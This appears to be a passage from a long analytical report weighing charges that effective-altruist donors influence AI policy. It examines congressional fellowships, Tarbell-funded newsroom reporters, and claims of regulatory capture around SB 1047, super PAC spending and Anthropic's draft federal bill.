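This is decent evidence that Coxon worried about AI before he joined OpenAI, but much weaker evidence that anyone arranged his exit. The careers advice was written for thousands of readers, not to direct one of them to resign at a particular time. The scholarship also seems unlikely to have been a way to recruit a future whistleblower, since he left four years after receiving it and spent three of those years helping to build the models the donors feared.

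Goertzel thinks it is "probably" no coincidence that Coxon resigned when he did. But by Goertzel's own account, Coxon left two months before his shares in Anthropic vested, so the timing cost him money. Goertzel also accepts that Coxon's fears seem "heartfelt", though Coxon could be sincere and still have had friends' help with publicity. A journalist could settle much of this by asking Coxon who read his post before he published it and whether anyone had arranged his interviews.

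### Published grants and little public notice

The charge is strongest on staffing. Private donors with strong and unusual views about AI helped decide who would advise Congress on it when few members knew much about the subject, and hardly anyone outside Washington noticed. The influence can outlast the fellowship, because many hosts go on to hire their fellows. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that having such fellows write laws on AI was "a conflict of interest".

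Defenders can correctly answer that Open Philanthropy's gifts to RAND and the funding for the first class of fellows were published, but the original source of much of Horizon's money is undisclosed. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists about $30 million in gifts to Horizon between 2022 and 2024. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this under its own name. About $17.4 million came through the National Philanthropic Trust, the Silicon Valley Community Foundation and Vanguard Charitable, which don't have to identify the donors whose money they pass on. That money may have come from Moskovitz, from other effective altruists or from people with no connection to the movement. Horizon told the Examiner that its donors "span the ideological spectrum", and it could support that claim by asking the largest ones for permission to name them.

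The other common reply is that industry does the same. Lazzaro notes that Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent nearly $69 million on lobbying in 2022, more than four times what Open Philanthropy gave RAND the following year. The industry also has a network. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* traces the campaign against AI laws to former staff of Targeted Victory, a Republican consulting firm. One of the firm's founders helps run the super PAC Leading the Future. Transformer's *The tech non-profit sending most of its money to the consultancy* describes an affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI. Its leader, Nathan Leamer, was reportedly at the White House shortly before Trump endorsed a federal override of state AI laws.

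Wang's reasoning would make this at least as alarming, since it involves money, shared staff and convenient timing. A simpler explanation is that companies that dislike state AI laws hired experienced people to fight them.

But one group's lobbying doesn't excuse another's, and Horizon's method is worse in one respect because its influence is harder to see. A lobbyist for Meta has to register and argue the company's case from outside the office, while a fellow advises from inside as a member of the staff, so colleagues and voters may never think to ask who pays. Congressional offices could solve most of this problem by listing on their websites every fellow they host, who pays for the position and which bills the fellow works on.

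## The charge that reporters are paid to spread alarm

Open Philanthropy, which paid for AI fellows in Congress, has also paid for reporters in newsrooms. Critics say these reporters spread the donors' fear of AI under the names of trusted news outlets. The critics' main target is the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit that has placed reporters at outlets including TIME, Bloomberg, NBC News and the *Guardian*.

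### How the fellowship works

Cillian Crosson founded Tarbell in 2022 after going through an incubator for new charities. Its main programme is a one-year fellowship. The Tarbell Center's *Fellowship* lists the current terms. Applicants take a work test and an interview with Tarbell before any newsroom interviews them. Fellows spend three months on a full-time course in AI and journalism, then nine months as reporters in a newsroom, sometimes followed by a second year. Tarbell pays them $75,000 to $120,000, or up to $135,000 for senior fellows, so the newsroom gets a full-time reporter without paying a salary.

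*AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that the newsroom's own editors supervise the fellow. Its sources were people familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media, which owns The Verge, and none would discuss the matter on the record.

Almost all of the Tarbell Center's money comes from donors in or near effective altruism. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, a page in a database of AI safety grants, lists about $26 million in gifts between 2022 and 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gave 89% of it and Jaan Tallinn gave 8%. The EA Infrastructure Fund gave about $593,000, and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, gave $150,000.

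Tarbell names every donor who gives more than $10,000 and asks newsrooms to tell readers about its support, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). But newsrooms decide what to disclose, and NBC News left out some of this information in 2025.

### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

That autumn NBC published a story by its Tarbell fellow about legal demands that OpenAI had sent to nonprofits critical of the company. One of the nonprofits in the story, the Future of Life Institute, had helped to fund Tarbell, which paid the reporter. Civic Tech Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* dates the institute's gift to 2024. OpenAI complained privately to NBC about the funding rather than the reporting, and NBC quietly added a disclosure.

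OpenAI was right about the disclosure, which NBC should have printed from the start. The institute's gift is less than 1% of the money Tarbell has received, so the fellow had little reason to protect the institute, but readers who didn't know about the gift could not judge that for themselves. Crosson said it was "telling" that OpenAI had tried to discredit the reporting without addressing its findings. An executive at another outlet that had worked with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward". OpenAI declined to comment.

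The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* followed in November 2025. It mentions NBC's disclosure, so the complaint had already had its effect. Tani, Semafor's media editor, noticed that the article appeared at about the time he began asking people about Tarbell. He made OpenAI's complaint public on 7 December. He also disclosed that Semafor had taken a Tarbell fellow that year and ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work.

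### The Examiner's review and the Post's 80 journalists

The Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. It also listed stories about chatbots that might encourage self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry in AI models and the energy that data centres use. Several of these topics are closer to Timnit Gebru's concerns than to the movement's, so the donors were also funding many stories about subjects other than human extinction.

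The Examiner didn't compare the fellows with other reporters at the same outlets, who may have covered the same subjects just as gloomily. It cited studies showing that negative headlines attract more readers, which gives every reporter a reason to write gloomy stories, whoever pays their salary. It also found some positive stories by fellows, such as one in the *South China Morning Post* about a Chinese company whose researchers had become more efficient with AI.

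The better evidence for the charge concerns which jobs survive. NBC announced major layoffs in October 2025, a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it did not have to pay. If a donor offers a free reporter on one subject to a newsroom that is cutting staff, the newsroom will publish more on that subject than it would have chosen to pay for.

On 14 May 2026 the *New York Post* went further and claimed that the "cult-like" movement had "embedded over 80 journalists in mainstream newsrooms". The basis of the figure is unclear, and it is much too high for the Tarbell fellowship alone, which had seven fellows in its 2024 class and 16 in its 2025 class. In a September 2025 appeal for donations, the Tarbell Center said it had supported more than 50 journalists since its founding, through 25 newsroom placements, more than 25 grants for reporting projects and three residencies for senior writers.

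The Post could have reached 80 by adding later grants to that total. If so, most of the 80 were not "embedded" anywhere, because Tarbell's grants, then worth $1,000 to $15,000 each, went to freelancers and already-employed reporters for particular pieces of work. The Post may also have counted sympathetic writers, since it described the *New York Times* columnist Ezra Klein as having deep ties to the movement.

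A blogger who supports effective altruism answered the article almost line by line in *The New York Post Releases the Most Idiotic Hitpiece*. The blogger points out that the Post criticized Klein for suggesting that readers give to the charities GiveWell recommends, which supply bednets and vitamin A. The Post also wrote that the movement thinks foreign aid is inefficient, although effective altruists were among the loudest critics of the cuts to American aid.

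The blogger's response to the number itself is weaker. He writes that newsrooms also employ vegetarians and Mormons and nobody is alarmed, but nobody pays newsrooms to hire them. A closer comparison would be a church that trained religion reporters, paid their salaries and offered them to newspapers. The reporters might do excellent work, but most readers would want to know about the church's role.

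### Influence without instructions

Crosson says a "strict firewall" separates Tarbell's funding from what fellows write. "Tarbell never directs coverage, assignments, or angles," he told Tani, and nobody has produced evidence that it does. Tani, who is uneasy about the arrangement, grants that fellows have broken legitimate news and have criticised Anthropic as well as OpenAI. The criticism of Anthropic counts against the idea that fellows write to please the main donors, whose foundation holds shares in the company.

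A firewall of this kind stops donors from interfering with a story, but Tarbell can influence coverage earlier, when it chooses and trains the candidates. It also has a view of the subject, and in its appeal to donors it says that advanced AI could arrive in 5 to 20 years and might bring bioterrorism, mass unemployment or a loss of human control. It lists "scepticism among journalists" about such risks as one reason newsrooms may fail to cover AI urgently enough, and it hopes every major newsroom will have a team that understands the risks.

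This is the critics' best evidence, and it comes from Tarbell itself. According to the Examiner, Tarbell states on its website that it judges applicants on "journalistic excellence and understanding of AI, not ideological alignment". Tarbell probably means this. But an organisation that thinks reporters are sceptical because they haven't looked closely at the evidence may well mistake a sceptical applicant for an ignorant one. Fellows also know that Tarbell sometimes pays for a second year at the same outlet, which gives them some reason to stay in its favour even if nobody mentions it.

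Tani concludes that editors "may want to think twice" about taking on such reporters when trust in the media is at a record low. A leading expert on the ethics of nonprofit media declined his request for an opinion because of ties to one of the organisations involved.

### Other donors who pay for reporting

News outlets have long taken money from donors who care about a subject. The Center for Public Integrity's *Our Donors* says that gifts support the center's work on the environment, immigration and money in politics but never decide its editorial direction. ProPublica lists two health foundations, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation and the Commonwealth Fund, among its larger donors. AJI, the nonprofit behind the Washington news site NOTUS, follows standards that allow gifts for coverage of particular topics as long as the newsroom controls what it publishes.

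Tarbell is within those standards if the host newsrooms actually control the work. But it differs importantly from an ordinary foundation because it helps find and train the reporters. A health foundation that gives to ProPublica, for example, leaves that to ProPublica.

The nearest equivalent in AI reporting comes from the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that supports journalism and has a different view of the danger. It gives reporters up to $25,000 each, with training and mentors, to investigate AI over ten months. *As Big Tech's Warnings Make Headlines, Meet the New AI Accountability Fellows*, the Center's introduction to nine of them, accuses technology companies of "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives". Anyone who thinks Tarbell's opinions disqualify its fellows should also think the Pulitzer Center's opinions disqualify these nine.

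OpenAI gives money to newsrooms too. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI* (2026), Tofel, the former head of ProPublica's business side, puts the company's cash gifts to American newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, which makes it the largest corporate supporter of American journalism. That is nearly as much as Tarbell has received from all its donors.

Most of the money OpenAI gives newsrooms pays for using AI rather than reporting on it. Axios' *OpenAI renews $5M bet on local news* (2026) describes a programme that helps local newsrooms build AI products. Nieman Lab's *The Lenfest Institute launches $10 million AI news program for big-city dailies* (2024) covers another, backed by OpenAI and Microsoft, through which the *Seattle Times* planned to use AI to help sell advertising. OpenAI doesn't choose who covers it, so its influence over any one story is probably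 weaker than Tarbell's could be. But it has a more direct financial interest in friendly coverage, and an editor who wants a grant renewed has a reason to go easy on the company.

Tofel, who has consulted for both of the nonprofits that pass on much of OpenAI's money, worries less about gifts from individuals who got rich from AI, because he expects many such donors with different motives. This gives little reassurance about Tarbell, which has received 89% of its money from one funder. He also tells newsrooms that build tools with an AI company's money to name the company as well as the intermediary. The same rule would help readers of Tarbell's fellows, since "The Tarbell Center supported this reporting" means nothing to most people. On a story about Anthropic, the note should include the facts that Tarbell's largest funder is Coefficient Giving and that the donors behind it have a stake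 in the company.

### Do fellows write differently from their colleagues?

Nobody seems to have tested this charge. The closest thing to evidence is a comment by Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several Tarbell journalists have interviewed. He found them better prepared than their senior colleagues, and their articles more accurate than most he had dealt with. He wrote this while recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell, and as a safety researcher he may not notice a slant he shares.

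A researcher could learn a lot from published articles alone:

1. Collect every AI story by the 16 fellows of the 2025 class, and every AI story by other reporters at the same outlets over the same nine months.
2. Remove the bylines and any note about funding.
3. Have readers who don't know the authors record each story's topic and tone, the people it quotes and whether it raises the prospect of catastrophe.
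4. Compare the two groups within each outlet.

Suppose 20% of the colleagues' stories and 30% of the fellows' mention the possibility of catastrophe. The researcher would need about 290 stories from each group, or about 18 from each fellow, to have an 80% chance of detecting that gap with the usual 5% risk of a false positive. The number needed in practice would be higher, because stories by the same reporter tend to be alike.

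A gap between fellows and other reporters would not show that Tarbell had changed anyone's mind, since people who apply for an AI fellowship probably worry about AI more than most reporters do. A researcher could test the effect of the training and the pay by comparing fellows with applicants who reached the newsroom interviews but narrowly missed a place. Comparing newsrooms would be a better test of the programme as a whole. If AI coverage became more alarmed in tone at outlets after a fellow arrived, but not at similar outlets without one, the critics would have much stronger evidence than a list of headlines.

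### Larger grants and a new dispute in 2026

Tarbell responded to a year of criticism by growing. Mediabistro's *Tarbell AI Journalism Fellowship* had advertised pay of $60,000 to $80,000 for the previous intake, so the top of the ordinary pay scale has risen by half. By October 2026 Tarbell's partners included CBS News, NPR, CNBC and *USA Today*, so the attacks had not kept large newsrooms from working with it.

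That month the Tarbell Center also announced a fund of at least $10 million, to be spent by the end of 2027. Its earlier grants had totaled about $400,000 over four years. NPR's Power and Influence team received $250,000, and $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a show that Kevin Roose and Casey Newton make in partnership with NPR. Roose said Tarbell had not interfered when it worked with Newton's newsletter, though the grant to his own show gives him a reason to speak well of it. *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism* (Roush, 2026) lists priorities that include investigations of AI companies and their lobbying, but also "AI's transformative potential".

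The new fund lets newsrooms hire their own staff, which answers part of the objection to the fellowship. But a newsroom that builds a team on a grant of up to $500,000 will find it harder to give up the money than one that hosts a reporter for nine months.

Tarbell has been more careful about some associations than others. In September 2026 it returned $28,650 that it had raised through Manifund, a funding platform, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty in the FTX case. It has kept its main donor, which provides a far larger share of its budget than the money it returned.

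In November the Poynter Institute, which trains journalists, published guidelines for funders whose donors, staff or board members have ties to organisations that newsrooms cover, according to Editor and Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders*. Days later, on 18 November, the *New York Times* published an essay on the beliefs of Anthropic's employees by Jasmine Sun, its newly hired opinion writer. Earlier that year Sun received $50,000 as a journalist in residence at Omidyar Network, a philanthropic organisation whose Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading began on 19 November. The essay didn't mention this, according to 凤凰网's *纽约时报AI专栏作者被曝接受Anthropic投资方资助，刊文未披露资金关系引独立性争议* (2026), which relays a report by the website ZeroHedge.

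Strom (2026) called the money "Anthropic funding" in *NYTimes*, a post on the conservative site HotAir. That is wrong, because the money came from a shareholder, not the company. There is no direct evidence that Omidyar Network influenced the essay, and the network says its journalists have full editorial control. Still, the *Times* should have told readers about the stipend, especially on the day Anthropic set the price of its shares. Critics also pointed to a grant Sun had received from Tarbell. Crosson replied that the grant had paid for a different article, about data centres, which had disclosed the funding when it appeared in August.

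## The charge that safety warnings serve commercial interests

Anthropic sells AI and also warns that AI could cause a catastrophe. Its accusers say the warnings help its business by frightening legislators into passing safety laws, which burden smaller competitors and let the biggest companies keep the market. In their account, effective altruists either give the companies a moral cause or share in the profits.

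### Baptists and bootleggers

Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules to serve the firms they should restrain, and it can happen without bribery. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that the leading AI companies could gain a great deal of political influence by legal means. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and those firms know far more than the officials who regulate them. Officials who realise they know too little ask experts for help, and many of those experts work for the companies.

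The economist Bruce Yandle described a version of this in 1983, when he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. In the 1970s he had reviewed proposed federal regulations and found, to his surprise, that some industries feared he would get rid of costly rules. *Bootleggers and Baptists* explained this using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong, which gave politicians a respectable reason to pass them. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws removed their legal competition for a day.

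In June 2023 Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the theory to AI in *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen, 2023). The Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens human existence. The bootleggers are chief executives who would make more money if regulation created "a cartel of government-blessed AI vendors" and protected it from startups and open-source software. He thinks the bootleggers usually win. His example is the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Reformers supported it because they wanted to stop banks from being too big to fail, but the same banks grew much larger afterward.

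Andreessen also suspected many of the Baptists, writing that anyone who draws a salary or a grant "to foster AI panic" is probably a bootlegger too. He linked to examples at universities and think tanks. Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of the essay, followed one link to a Stanford project that had found many benefits in AI as well as some dangers. Andreessen would himself be a bootlegger for the other side by this test, since his firm invests in AI companies and would lose money if regulation held them back.

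His analogy also leaves out that an AI company will usually have to obey the safety law it asks for. Bootleggers were already breaking the law, so Sunday closing laws did them no harm. An AI company gains only if the law hurts its competitors more, which depends mainly on which companies the law covers.

### How a safety rule could favour a large company

A safety law could help a large developer in the following way:

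1. The law requires tests, audits and reports that cost about the same for every developer, whatever its size.
2. A large company spreads the cost over billions of dollars in sales, while a small one can't.
3. Some small companies close, sell themselves to a larger one or never start.
4. The large company picks up their customers and can charge more.
5. Its extra profit exceeds what it spends on complying.

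Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year and both companies normally keep 20% of their revenue as profit.

| | Large company | Small company |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $20 million |
| Profit before the law | $2 billion | $4 million |
| Cost of complying | $5 million | $5 million |
| Cost as a share of revenue | 0.05% | 25% |
| Profit after the law | $1.995 billion | A loss of $1 million |

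If the small company and others like it close, and the large company's revenue rises by 1% as a result, the large company earns another $20 million in profit, four times what it spent on complying. It would therefore have a financial reason to lobby for the law even if the law made nobody safer.

Now suppose the law exempts every developer that spends less than $100 million training a model. The small company pays nothing and keeps its $4 million. The large company is $5 million worse off and gains no customers, so it has no commercial reason to want the law.

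An exemption weakens the charge of capture but does not refute it. A challenger with $500 million in revenue that trains a $150 million model would have to comply and would spend 1% of its revenue doing so, 20 times the large company's share. Officials might lower the threshold later. Small companies may also depend on free models that a large developer might stop releasing if the law made it liable for how others used them. Opponents of a California bill made versions of these arguments in 2024.

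### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. According to a June analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and more than $100 million to train. No model known at the time was that large. Before training such a model, a developer would have to write a safety plan and be able to shut the model down. Before releasing it, the developer would have to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million in damage.

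Developers would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and, from 2028, hire outside auditors. A first violation could cost a developer up to 10% of what it had spent on the model, excluding labour, and later violations up to 30%. A new state office would oversee these rules. From 2027 it could change the threshold for computing operations, but only the legislature could change the $100 million threshold.

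The bill also covered some companies that modified other developers' models. By the time it reached Governor Gavin Newsom, it exempted companies that had spent less than $10 million on the changes, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Very few startups spend that much adapting a model.

### The sponsors and their supposed stakes

The lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, the youth group Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047. The California Senate Judiciary Committee also listed labour organisations and some tech companies among the bill's supporters. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1.

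Opponents of California's AI bill SB-1047 used effective altruism to dismiss it. In the summer of 2024, someone posted a list of the bill's supporters with ties to the movement, some of them through Jaan Tallinn's money. Garry Tan, the chief executive of the startup incubator Y Combinator, replied, "EA just doing EA things" (Goldman, 2024, *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*). The ties did exist, and the Center for AI Safety, for example, had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy. But Tan gave no reason to think the bill was bad, and Y Combinator had its own interest in the outcome because it funds startups.

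Brandon Gorrell made a more serious accusation in July on the website Pirate Wires. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a company that sells tools for testing the safety of AI models. Gorrell argued that Hendrycks could profit from a market that his own bill would create, and that his group had written the bill "in all but name". Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the group's lobbying arm, had said that it gave technical advice and that Wiener's office made the final decisions.

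Hendrycks replied that the bill called for audits like an accounting firm's, which would check whether a company had done what it promised. He said Gray Swan had no plans to offer them. In response, Gorrell made the good point that an auditor would need test results, and that a company could buy Gray Swan's tools to produce them.

This was a real conflict of interest, and Hendrycks should have dealt with it before he testified for the bill. He did so within about ten days of the article. Gray Swan (2024) announced on 25 July that he was giving up his entire stake and would stay on as an unpaid adviser. The company added that it took no position on the bill and would not become an auditor. Someone who had backed the bill to profit from Gray Swan would have had strong reason to keep the shares, since the bill was still advancing through the legislature.

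Some of the opposition to the bill relied on false claims. Y Combinator said in a letter, signed by more than 130 startup founders, that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse of their software. The bill's criminal penalty was for perjury, so it would have applied to people who lied to the state about their models. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) found that opponents had also misdescribed which developers the bill covered, the fact most relevant to the charge of capture.

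### Who lobbied for what

If SB 1047 would have protected the largest developers from competition, they should have welcomed it. Most of them fought it.

| Company or group | Would the bill cover its largest models? | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Yes, above the threshold | Against. It said California would become one of the world's "least favorable" places to develop AI |
| Meta | Yes, above the threshold | Against. It said developers would be less likely to release open-source models |
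| OpenAI | Yes, above the threshold | Against. It wanted federal rules instead |
| Anthropic | Yes, above the threshold | Against in July, cautiously favourable in August |
| Y Combinator and the startup founders | Almost no startup would reach it | Against. They said vague language could "kill California tech" |

The letters from Google, Meta and the founders appear in The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). Their opposition is strong evidence against the simplest version of the charge, in which big companies wanted the bill because it would crush small ones, but it doesn't show that they would dislike every safety law. Sam Altman had asked Congress to regulate AI in May 2023, and OpenAI (2024) repeated its support for federal rules in its letter opposing SB 1047. A company can fight a state bill it had little part in writing and still hope for a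 federal one that suits it better.

Anthropic's record is mixed. Dario Amodei said in June 2024 that it was too early for a law of this kind. On 23 July the company wrote that it did not support the bill and proposed a long list of amendments (Anthropic 2024). These would have abolished the new state office, let companies decide what went into their safety plans, and stopped the state from punishing a company before any harm had occurred, except for dishonesty, failure to follow its plan or an imminent catastrophe. They would also have given companies 15 days instead of 72 hours to report an incident. In return, a developer whose poor safety plan contributed to a catastrophe would have shared the liability for it.

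Most of these changes would have made the law easier on Anthropic. One, which also bears directly on competition, would have deleted a section requiring large developers to publish their prices and barring them from discriminating unlawfully among customers. Anthropic correctly said that the section had nothing to do with catastrophes, but it was one of the few parts of the bill that protected small companies from large ones. That makes the request the best starting point for a critic looking for self-interest. However, Anthropic also proposed the $10 million exemption for companies that modify existing models, which helped small companies.

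Legislators adopted many of the amendments. On 21 August Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though he wasn't certain. Anthropic (2024) acknowledged in its letter that the burden would fall on large developers like itself, "while largely exempting smaller players". Anthropic already had a safety plan, so the law would have cost it less than a rival without one. But Google and OpenAI had similar plans and still opposed the bill.

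The best argument that SB 1047 would have hurt small companies was about open-source models, which developers release for anyone to use and modify. Startups built products on them without paying OpenAI or Anthropic. Meta warned that developers would be less willing to release such models if the law held them responsible for other people's misuse. If so, startups would have had to buy from companies with closed models, such as Anthropic. This is plausible, though nobody knows how large the effect would have been. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the AI company Databricks, predicted that Chinese open-source models would overtake American ones within a year if the bill passed. The best open models are now Chinese, even though the bill never became law.

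Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it applied only to the most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous (Newsom, 2024). This objection is nearly the opposite of the charge of capture, because a bill that met it would have covered smaller developers, and the worked example above suggests that large companies would have gained more from such a bill.

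### David Sacks and Jack Clark

A year later the charge reached the White House. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic’s AI Principles Make It a White House Target*) and described AI as "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine" (Quartz, *Tensions are brewing between Anthropic and the White House over AI regulation*).

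David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser and a venture capitalist, answered on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was damaging startups. *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) includes the full post.

Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company. Nolan (2025) reports in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* that Amodei published a rebuttal a week after the accusation and aligned himself with Vice President JD Vance.

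Sacks was right that Anthropic had worked for state laws. Amodei later listed the company's "key role" in SB 53, the narrower safety law that California passed in 2025, among its achievements, and said it had argued for a stronger version. But Sacks's charge also depends on such laws hurting startups, and SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Startups are also Anthropic's customers, so it would lose sales if they closed.

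Clark's essay is weak evidence of fear-mongering unless he was insincere, and Sacks offered no evidence that he was. People rarely sell a product by calling it a mysterious creature that frightens them, although a warning that AI is dangerously powerful may also persuade customers that it is worth buying. Clark could be sincere and still be wrong, so a legislator would do better to ask what a proposed rule would cost and what it would prevent.

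### OpenAI's demands on its critics

OpenAI pursued a similar suspicion through the courts in 2025. In its lawsuit with Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI company, it subpoenaed documents from several nonprofits that had criticised it, to find out whether Musk was behind the criticism. Tani calls these subpoenas legal threats. The suspicion had some basis, because Musk had once donated to the Future of Life Institute.

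But OpenAI also asked Encode for its private messages about SB 53, a safety bill Encode had sponsored. The messages would show how Encode had lobbied for the bill, and most would reveal nothing about Musk. Nathan Calvin, who by then worked for Encode, said publicly that Musk had not funded it. He said Encode had refused to hand over the messages and that OpenAI never replied.

OpenAI could have asked each group only for a list of its donors. Answering a subpoena usually means hiring a lawyer, a fixed cost like those in the worked example. The expense would be negligible for a company of OpenAI's size, but it might make a small nonprofit hesitate to criticise OpenAI again.

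### Leading the Future against Alex Bores

In 2026 the dispute over AI laws moved into congressional elections. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation, had raised over $100 million and entered nearly 30 races by late June, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler’s Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary* lists Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale among the PAC's donors. An opposing group of committees favoured safety laws. The main one, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic, and Wang traces money from its parent organisation to another committee, Jobs and Democracy PAC.

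The two sides fought hardest over Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman running in the Democratic primary for a seat in Manhattan. He had co-written the RAISE Act, which sets safety requirements for companies that build the most advanced models, and a version of it became state law in 2025 (*The $27 million AI proxy war over Alex Bores* (2026)). Leading the Future spent $8 million opposing him, while groups that favoured safety laws spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026).

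One advertisement against Bores criticized him for having worked at Palantir, whose software American immigration authorities use. The criticism was odd because the super PAC behind it had taken money from one of Palantir's founders. It probably suited Manhattan Democrats better than an attack on effective altruism, which many of them had never heard of.

Bores lost the Democratic primary on 23 June to Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35% with 85% of the vote counted (Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler* (2026)). Leading the Future had targeted Bores, but forecasters had expected Lasher to win, and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg had contributed $10 million to support him. Lasher then promised to pursue the same AI regulations as Bores and told both sets of donors, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you."

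Nationally, committees on the two sides had spent more than $50 million by late June. Those that favoured safety laws spent nearly $28 million, and those that opposed them spent $22 million. Rogelberg quotes Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, as saying that much of this spending is a message to other politicians. Leading the Future wants them to expect an attack if they regulate AI without the industry's input, and Public First Action wants them to expect help if they do.

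Kovacevich's group had opposed SB 1047, but his reading fits the spending, since $27 million is a lot for one of 435 House seats. He also thinks Leading the Future might never have existed if Anthropic hadn't pushed for state laws.

The contest gives some support to the charge that Anthropic uses its money to shape the rules that will govern it. A voter who saw an advertisement from Jobs and Democracy PAC would have to trace the money through another organisation to find Anthropic. The contest gives less support to the claim that Anthropic wants to burden smaller rivals. Bores's law binds the most advanced developers, including Anthropic, and the investors who spent millions to defeat him also have stakes in some of those developers.

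### Anthropic's draft bill

The best evidence that Anthropic seeks rules to suit itself appeared on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. It was a variation on the FRONTIER Act, the main AI safety bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the organisations that evaluate AI models would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The draft would also override some state laws.

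Safety advocates called the proposal too weak. Calvin argued that it set "an enormously high bar" for the government to stop a dangerous system and that its language seemed designed to prevent states from doing so. Mowshowitz found it stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He doubted that passing it would be better than passing nothing, because it would override so much state law. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

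A company comes close to textbook regulatory capture when it writes the law it must obey and makes itself hard to stop. Anthropic can answer that companies commonly draft bills for Congress, that legislators can change them, and that its draft would still add federal duties where few exist. It had also publicly asked for something similar since 2024, when it told California that the state should rarely act before harm occurred. These points are fair but don't explain why the company kept the draft confidential.

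The draft also fits badly with Sacks's allegation that Anthropic was frightening people into heavy state regulation, because in it Anthropic proposed light federal regulation that would override state laws. Many startups and investors want the same thing, because one national law is cheaper to comply with than many state laws. The draft gives more support to the signatories of the MisAnthropic Statement, who accuse Anthropic of wanting to be regulated too little.

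In October Amodei replied to Calvin at length. He conceded that Anthropic could have handled the bill better and listed decisions that had helped safety at a commercial cost. The company had backed SB 53 when AI regulation was unpopular, delayed a model called Mythos, put strict biological safeguards on its products and refused to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz accepts that these choices were expensive, though he thinks other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them.

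### Greed and fanaticism

Critics often accuse the same people of greed and of fanaticism. In his essay, Andreessen describes a scheme to form a cartel, then calls concern about AI risk a "cult" whose members have "whipped themselves into a frenzy". Sacks accused Anthropic of a calculated business strategy in October 2025, and a month later blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of billionaires from the movement.

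The accusations of fanaticism and profiteering predict different behaviour. A fanatic who thinks AI will kill everyone should want the strictest law available, even if it bankrupts the companies he has invested in. A profiteer should want a law that costs his rivals more than it costs him, and he should fight any law that might stop him from selling his product. Nobody can be both in the plain sense of the words, because only the fanatic believes the warnings.

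Both accusations could be true of different people, as in Yandle's theory. The fight over SB 1047 partly fits this. Groups with money from the movement sponsored a strict bill, and Anthropic worked to soften it. But Andreessen thought the Baptists would give the bootleggers cover, and by 2026 some of the Baptists were criticising Anthropic rather than making it look respectable. Calvin publicly attacked Anthropic's bill, and Hendrycks's organisation published the MisAnthropic Statement.

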